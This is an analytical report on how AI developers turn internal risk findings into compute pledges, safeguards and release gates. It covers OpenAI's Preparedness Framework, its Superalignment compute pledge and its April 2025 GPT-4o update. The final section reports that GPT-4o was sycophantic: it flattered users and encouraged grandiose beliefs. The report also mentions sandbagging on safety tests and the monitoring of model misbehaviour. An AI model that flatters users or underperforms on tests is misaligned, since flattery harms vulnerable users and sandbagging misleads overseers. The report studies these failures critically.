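# How AI developers turn internal risk findings into safety budgets and release gates

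## How a risk finding is meant to become money, staff or a release decision

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, test those models for dangerous abilities and investigate incidents in which a model did something it should not have. Some of this work leads to a risk finding, which is a conclusion within the company, based on a test, an incident or an expert's judgement, that a model or practice could cause serious harm. A finding protects people only if the company acts on it, which it may not do. The company can spend money, set aside computing capacity ("compute"), move staff, or hold a model back until the problem is under control.

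Since 2023 several developers have published rules about which response should follow a risk finding, and when. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. In these documents, generally called safety frameworks, developers set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability, and attach safeguards to each. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what it does, cutting it off from the internet or limiting who may use it.

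### The route from finding to gate

In an invented example, a developer has finished pre-training a new model, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The developer is now using reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Partway through this stage, a team tests the model on hacking exercises, and it gets into systems that every earlier model had failed to break into.

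OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps that should follow, in order. The exercises count as "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a laboratory study by an outside evaluator.

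A finding can also start with an incident. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, staff grade the severity of an incident when they learn of it, look for the root cause and work on longer-term fixes. What they learn can inform later risk assessments.

The next step is the determination, the formal decision on whether the finding meets a threshold. At OpenAI, staff put the test scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which weighs all the evidence. Scores alone do not settle the decision, so much depends on how the developer treats uncertainty. OpenAI has counted thresholds as crossed when it could not rule that out. It tightened controls on its Astra model for this reason in August 2026, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical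 cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, determined in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models of that strength, but it did not change its determination.

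Once a model crosses a threshold, someone has to build any missing safeguards. A finding should turn into a budget at this step, but it is the least detailed part of the procedure. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards early, when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. The resulting Safeguards Report should cover how harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The only line on resources is in an appendix. It makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for resourcing the framework and gives "additional work on safeguards where necessary" as an example. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend longer-term investments. OpenAI doesn't specify a sum, a headcount or a deadline for any of this work.

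Meanwhile the model stays at a release gate, a point past which training, internal use or release may not proceed until stated conditions are met. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The gate before internal deployment matters because a model that can break into computer systems could do so from inside the company before any customer uses it.

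Gates can be quite small. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of critical security boundaries is false.

The last step is a check that the team has met its exit criteria, the conditions for ending a pause or letting staff return to their earlier work. Ideally the evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling safety cases "an aspirational north star", less rigorous than those of aviation or nuclear power, but it had introduced them by November, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

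Under the published framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards good enough, ask for more testing, or propose further measures, which OpenAI wants to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no number for this. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection seems right, because two honest reviewers could read the same report and reach opposite answers.

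### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm, with two thresholds for each: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

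A model at OpenAI's High level significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat. In cybersecurity, it means removing a bottleneck to large operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI may keep developing such a model under suitable security controls, but may not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

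A model at the Critical level poses a danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it. In all three categories, it also committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

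That last commitment is the strongest in the document, but the halt ends once OpenAI itself has specified a standard. The separate duty to have adequate safeguards during development still applies afterwards, but it depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

Staff have a much weaker case for funding when a finding falls outside the three categories. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage policies and misuse investigations. It placed five other concerns in a research tier, including sandbagging (a model underperforming on safety tests) and the ability to act over long periods without human direction. OpenAI mostly promises to study these concerns further, or to do extra safeguards work on them if a model has already reached High for another reason.

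### The clause on rivals

OpenAI may also relax the safeguards it requires in a given area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. Such a release raises the danger in the world whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's own precautions then achieve less. Before making the change, OpenAI must judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

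There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Safeguards cost money and drive away some legitimate users, and they may prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A company whose rule allowed no exceptions might drop the rule altogether, with less explanation. But the clause ties a developer's standard to those of its competitors. If every developer had the same clause, the common standard would tend to settle just above that of the least careful one. Only the first condition, on overall risk, works against this, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

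Competitors' models can also affect release decisions through OpenAI's ordinary procedure. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one of its four inputs is the baseline risk from other companies' models already in use. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this input, so a competitor's release could influence a decision without public acknowledgement.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

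At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy, accepts any remaining risk and supplies the resources. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision where necessary.

The advisory group has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision for the group. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board is therefore the only formal check that does not depend on the chief executive, and it may step in but is not required to. In the November 2026 post, OpenAI describes the advisory group's role even more loosely, saying that determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with it.

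Anthropic has moved more of the formal authority up to its board and outside trustees. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint some of the company's directors. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite that also withdrew a pledge to pause, requires both the board and the Trust to approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI's clause on rivals requires no such special approval.

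In version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust regular briefings and let it request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which periodically assess the danger from all its deployed models. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, includes external review in the procedures for Risk Reports and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

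How much these approvals constrain Anthropic is open to dispute. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi counts the chief executive, a second senior officer, the board and the Trust as "veto points" on big advances in capability, and considers them among the most important parts of version 3.0. But he also points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders are ultimately trusting the company.

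Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, uses councils to decide how to respond to risk findings. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council would approve the response when a model reached a warning level. A model past a threshold could go to general release only if a governance body found its safety case adequate. That version did not specify which council would make the final decision. Google issued a further version in September 2025.

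### The revision announced in August 2026

OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's stated reason was that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached those thresholds.

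OpenAI seems not to have published a successor to the April 2025 text by December 2026, though it may have released a revision that drew little notice. At the end of September, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The April 2025 text contains no equivalent of the stage-by-stage safety reviews and the safety cases of November. Outsiders therefore have to judge OpenAI's conduct partly against a document the company has said it is replacing, and partly against blog posts.

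### Four things a developer can commit

A safety budget can consist of money, compute, staff or time. A developer can promise any of them in good faith and still fail to deliver.

Announced safety funding is hard to trace. A sum may cover several years, or include security spending that the company needed anyway to protect its trade secrets. The money may also arrive when safety work is limited by a shortage of engineers or chips rather than funding.

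Safety researchers often lack compute more than anything else, and developers tend to promise it without stating a baseline. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was increasing the compute devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act, Axios reported. Without a stated starting level, that increase could be one per cent or tenfold. A percentage helps only if readers know what it is a percentage of. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (used to run models rather than train them) of the work being monitored, according to Help Net Security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as "a fifth of the machine". That would be true only if the monitored work used all of OpenAI's compute, and even then the monitoring would take a sixth of the new total. If the monitored work used a tenth of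 OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would use about 2% of it. A team can also have a compute quota on paper and still wait behind product work for chips.

Staff who change teams can keep their old deadlines, or drift back once attention has moved on. They can also move from one safety project to another. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of dated safety goals, recorded in May that the company had postponed the first phase of two experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30. Anthropic wanted the resources for a broader programme of security improvements, which it judged would do more good. That may well have been the right decision, but it also means that a company can keep its total safety effort constant while delaying a particular commitment by four and a half months.

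Of the four, delay hurts a company in a race the most, so it is the most convincing when it happens. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the stricter controls in August 2026 that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met, in remarks quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Such a pause has no fixed end date and lasts until a condition is met. But a developer can also pause only the work it can most easily spare, or present a delay already caused by engineering problems as caution. A pause with an end date but no exit criteria may end before the original problem is fixed.

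### A test of commitment

Because the word "commitment" covers so much, the cases in the following sections face the same six questions.

- How much has the developer promised, and of what total?
- By when? For a pause the answer may be a condition instead of a date, provided that the condition is definite.
- Who owns it? There should be a person or team with authority over the resource, as well as responsibility for the result.
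- Who can waive it, and does a waiver leave a public trace?
- What happens if the developer misses it?
- Can outsiders check, or do they have only the company's word?

The answers can be uneven even for a promise that went well, as one of Anthropic's roadmap goals shows. In February 2026 the company promised to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections) at least as good as the combined efforts of the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording, including the target date, a statement of "moderate confidence" and the test for completion. In October Anthropic declared the goal met. Its automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other.

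The goal had a very clear date and definition of success for a corporate promise, but it included no figure for staff or compute. Anthropic set the test, ran it and announced the result itself, and a fuller account is still to come. The outcome was less clear-cut for the two experimental security projects, which Anthropic reported on at the same time. It described their goals as "broadly achieved" but noted that it had put little work into the matching physical security controls.

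Developers answer the question about missed promises least often. Anthropic did answer it in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed several lapses. In one, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. It said that the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a lapse that outsiders would have struggled to find, but it responded by loosening the rule, extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

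Which questions matter most depends on the case. For compute, the main uncertainties are the total amount and whether the team ever received its share. A release gate is usually all or nothing, so the amount hardly matters, and the main questions are who can open it and on what evidence.

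## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, 2023–2024

In July 2023, five months before it published its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to research on controlling superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), which did not yet exist. The risk finding behind the promise was an expert judgement, not the result of a test or an incident. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might even lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way of controlling such a system.

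Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to follow human intent. OpenAI aligned ChatGPT mainly by showing people samples of its answers and training it towards the ones they preferred, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike set up a new team, called Superalignment, to find methods within four years for aligning models whose work people could no longer judge. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, test whether they could trust it, and then run it at very large scale to look for those methods.

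This plan relied far more on computing power than on staff. In a podcast interview, Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described it as a bet on turning compute into alignment. The team had about 20 members, and he doubted that it would ever pass 100. He said OpenAI chose 20% because the figure was large enough to show a serious commitment, while a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could still train leading models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly larger than all the others combined.

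### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Soon after it closed, six people familiar with its work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it anything close to the 20% of compute it had been promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team had no separate reserve and drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

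Researchers who needed more computing power between the quarterly meetings could ask for "flex" compute, or extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

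The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. After a staff revolt Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said access to compute got worse from then on, and Kahn reports that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its share. Another source said the problems began in the team's first days. If so, the boardroom fight can't be the main explanation, and the refusals look more like the normal result of making a long-term research team compete with product work for compute every quarter.

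OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned on May 17. The company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him but put more emphasis on rigorous testing of models already under development and less on theoretical work on how to make future ones safe.

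The evidence is fairly strong that the team was short of computing power, but much weaker on how short. The six accounts agree on the main point, and Leike supported part of it under his own name. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that threatened their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune before publication. But the accounts rely on people's recollections, not allocation records, and people close to one team may not have known what OpenAI was spending on related work elsewhere. The "1% or 2%" in Kahn's article is one source's example of how OpenAI might have scheduled the first years of the pledge, not a measurement of what the team got.

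In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz again raised the question of whether Altman keeps his word. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), they drew on memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, had compiled alleged deceptions. The memos bear on whether colleagues trusted Altman, but establishing the team's share of compute would require allocation records or testimony from people who had seen them.

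### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI defended itself only after five US senators wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024. They asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company would continue to uphold the promise, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. He gave no current percentage and no schedule. Altman made the same point the next day, describing a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI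 Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

The original announcement supports about half of this reply, because it contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening lines, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, it dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says it expects many teams to contribute. Leike had also taken the broader view well before the dispute. In the summer of 2023, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to him that the team must have an extraordinary amount of compute per person. Leike answered that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Another team might use much of the compute to scale up a method that Superalignment had developed.

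OpenAI was right that it had not promised the full 20% to one team. But it had named a specific problem, and "safety" covers much more than that. In the same announcement, it described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. A reader in 2023 had no reason to think that the 20% would also go to those efforts.

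The difference could be large. Leike told Filan that the work of aligning OpenAI's current models had moved out of his old team and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. Under the broad definition, OpenAI could count the compute those people used for training and testing ChatGPT, much of which it would have needed anyway to sell a good product. It could then meet the pledge without adding any compute to research on superintelligence. OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown, so it isn't known whether it counted this way.

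The other terms changed too. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Kwon kept the reference to compute already secured but replaced the four years with a "multi-year period". Altman dropped both limits and wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources". Taken literally, his version promises far more compute than the original, though for a less specific purpose. The senators had also left out "secured to date", which made it easier for OpenAI to answer a question about its present spending by restating an old promise.

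### How much compute 20% could mean

The phrase "secured to date" was ambiguous from the start. Leike explained in both interviews that it covered the compute OpenAI could use at the time and the compute it had already ordered, so later purchases did not count. The South China Morning Post nevertheless described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which is easy to read as a fifth of everything the company would have in that period. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion as it acquired more compute, Leike did not promise that it would. He said the team might need less, or might need more and have to go back and ask.

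This left open how fast OpenAI would hand over the compute. One of Kahn's sources said the team never received a clear method for calculating the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or a little each year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

As an illustration, let S be the amount of computing OpenAI could do in one year with the capacity it had at the time of the pledge. Twenty per cent of S, spread evenly over four years, is 5% of S a year. If the company's capacity triples every year, it has S in the first year, 3S in the second, 9S in the third and 27S in the fourth, for a total of 40S. The table gives the safety share of each year's compute under four readings of the pledge.

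| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of S, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2S |
| 20% of S, with 1% of S in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2S |
| A fifth of the original capacity, reserved for all four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8S |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8S |

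The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Someone who took "20%" to mean the last row would have expected a fifth of all OpenAI's computing over the period, but the first two rows each come to 0.5%. In the third row, the company gives up a fifth of its original chips for the full four years, yet their share of its computing falls below 1% by the end.

Tripling is a realistic assumption. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's capacity, measured by electrical power, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI released these figures in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). They don't give a value for S, because the pledge dates from July 2023 and the 2023 figure describes the end of that year, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes.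 Power understates the growth in computing, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth in OpenAI's computing power at around four times a year once efficiency is included. At that rate, the evenly spread pledge would fall below 0.1% of capacity in the fourth year.

Counting purchase orders, by contrast, makes the pledge larger. If OpenAI was using S and had ordered twice that amount, it had "secured" 3S, and the pledge, spread evenly over four years, would fall from 15% of capacity in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI did not publish the size of its orders, so outsiders could not work out the pledge in chips even if they knew how many chips it was running.

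A slow start could have been reasonable in itself. Leike told Filan that the team still had a lot to learn about using the compute well, and that it should have the automated researcher mostly finished about three years in. The biggest demand for chips would come after that. An even schedule might have left expensive hardware idle in 2023, so a company could have delivered most of the compute in the last year in good faith.

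The refused requests are hard to reconcile with this defence because, according to the sources, the team already had experiments it wanted to run and could not get the chips. Leike had also told Wiblin he was pretty confident of getting more than the 20% if the team had a good plan for using it. But the team struggled to get much smaller amounts, and OpenAI closed it long before the years in which a delayed schedule would have provided the computing power.

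Even so, the sources' statement that the team never got close to 20% does not prove that OpenAI broke its literal promise. If the compute was to be delivered evenly over four years, OpenAI would have owed only about 4% of S after ten months, and it could have given part of that to other teams. On the most permissive reading, it had until July 2027 to deliver the whole amount. OpenAI could say in 2024 that it was upholding the commitment, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI accepted credit for a large promise that sounded immediate, then treated the team at the centre of it like any other team requesting chips.

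### Who could have enforced the pledge

The pledge specified 20% and, in its first version, a period of four years. It had no agreed schedule, and OpenAI did not disclose the total against which the 20% would be measured. Sutskever and Leike were responsible for producing the research, but other executives controlled the chips. Those executives could turn down a request without a formal waiver, and a refusal left no public record. Outsiders found out because people on or near the team talked to a reporter.

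OpenAI also attached no penalty to missing the pledge. Leike had told Filan that if the team failed to reach its research goal in four years, it would have to tell the public. There was no similar duty to report a shortfall in compute, though a shortfall would have made failure more likely and would have shown up years earlier.

OpenAI could have fixed most of this by setting a number of GPU-hours for each quarter and giving someone outside the ordinary budget process the authority to release them. Reserved chips may stand idle when researchers aren't ready for them, and a published figure would help competitors estimate the company's capacity. But OpenAI could have let other teams borrow unused hours if they returned them later, and it could have shown the schedule to its board without publishing it.

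## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts and a release that went ahead

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought that a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released it to hundreds of millions of people anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

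Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI itself. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2, in which it called the release a mistake. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used these interviews in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* to add names and events that the company had left out.

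### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend users posted examples of the chatbot's new personality. Fortune reported that when one person said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot responded with enthusiastic encouragement. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

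OpenAI traced the problem to the model's training. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, and their weights shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

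### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

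The remaining check was OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behavior. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going, and it praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the article places this before the release. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves and reviewers recorded only a vague complaint in the formal review. If so, the most useful part of the finding, that the concern was sycophancy, did not reach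 the people who made the decision.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included an instruction to avoid it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its release decisions.

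OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly dealt with malicious users trying to cause harm, so a chatbot that was too agreeable to ordinary users could pass them. Flattery also did not fit any of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework, from which OpenAI had removed persuasion that month. The testers therefore had no threshold to cite, and no written rule required anyone to act on their doubts.

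OpenAI did not name the people who weighed the evidence. Its account says that "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. The Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but does not say who made the final decision.

### Why user approval outweighed the doubts

The A/B test showed a gain in the share of users who returned daily or weekly, which by April 2025 had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. The testers had only an impression that HH was worse than the previous version, and could not say how much worse it was or how many people it might affect. OpenAI later described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". To outweigh those results, the testers needed evidence that the company had no means of collecting.

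But the trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used similar ratings to help judge it. A high score showed that the training had raised approval, but not whether people approved because the answers were useful or because they were flattering. Picking the most popular of several candidates probably made this problem worse, because if flattery raises approval, the most popular version is likely to be one of the more flattering ones. The testers were judging the model's manner directly, so their impression deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

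The trial also measured reactions over too short a time. OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy praise at first but find it irritating by the twentieth answer, and a vulnerable user may come to depend on it.

OpenAI had some reason to look closely at a rise in daily use before counting it as a success. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This pattern doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may simply use it more.

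People who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues had warned earlier that relying too much on user feedback could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on this feedback because GPT-4o was so successful with users, according to the Journal article reproduced in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025).

The decision is easier to defend given what OpenAI knew at the time. Experts who try every new version will often find something odd, and a company that stopped for each vague objection would release very little. How much weight "slightly off" deserved depends partly on how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI did not give that figure.

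Still, OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week or two instead of launching or abandoning it. In that time it could have built a rough test, for example by showing the model bad business plans and counting how often it praised them. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions a deadline that would have ruled this out. A short delay would have done OpenAI little harm, and the test would have let others check the testers' impression.

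### The promise to block launches

OpenAI's main response was to announce that problems in areas such as hallucination (making up facts), deception, reliability and personality would formally count as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

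The rule allows testers' judgements to be considered, but OpenAI did not say how strong they must be, how many testers have to object, who decides whether their concerns are serious enough, or whether anyone has to record the reasons for overruling them. OpenAI still planned to weigh qualitative evidence against quantitative evidence. The people who approved HH could have followed this rule and reached the same decision.

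The new sycophancy tests may have done more, because they turned this worry into a score that could be weighed against user approval. But they don't help with unfamiliar faults. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything, and it may have only its testers' judgement to rely on for problems that nobody has learned to measure.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has used the rule. The company did not promise to announce blocked launches, so a team could hold back a model under the rule without the public knowing. Neither the Times investigation nor the Journal article describes such a case.

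The Journal reported that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in spring 2025 and put more resources into the problem, but it did not say how much. The company said it had also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on later models. GPT-5, released in August, was less effusive. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

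In October Turley declared another "Code Orange", this time about competition. He told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had contributed to the April failure. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

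That same month, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay another model, GPT-5.2, according to the article that Low reproduced. The employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, so although the decision resembles the one in April, it isn't evidence that OpenAI ignored a safety concern or broke its new rule.

### Harm to users

The rollback removed HH but not the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reports that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH, but did not mention that it was still sycophantic.

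This makes it difficult to say how much harm the April release itself caused. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters don't give a rate, and many of these cannot be blamed on a version that was fully available for only a few days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the April release.

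Altman said in October 2025 that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show what caused these signs, since any group that large will include many people who are ill. OpenAI says it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to such illness.

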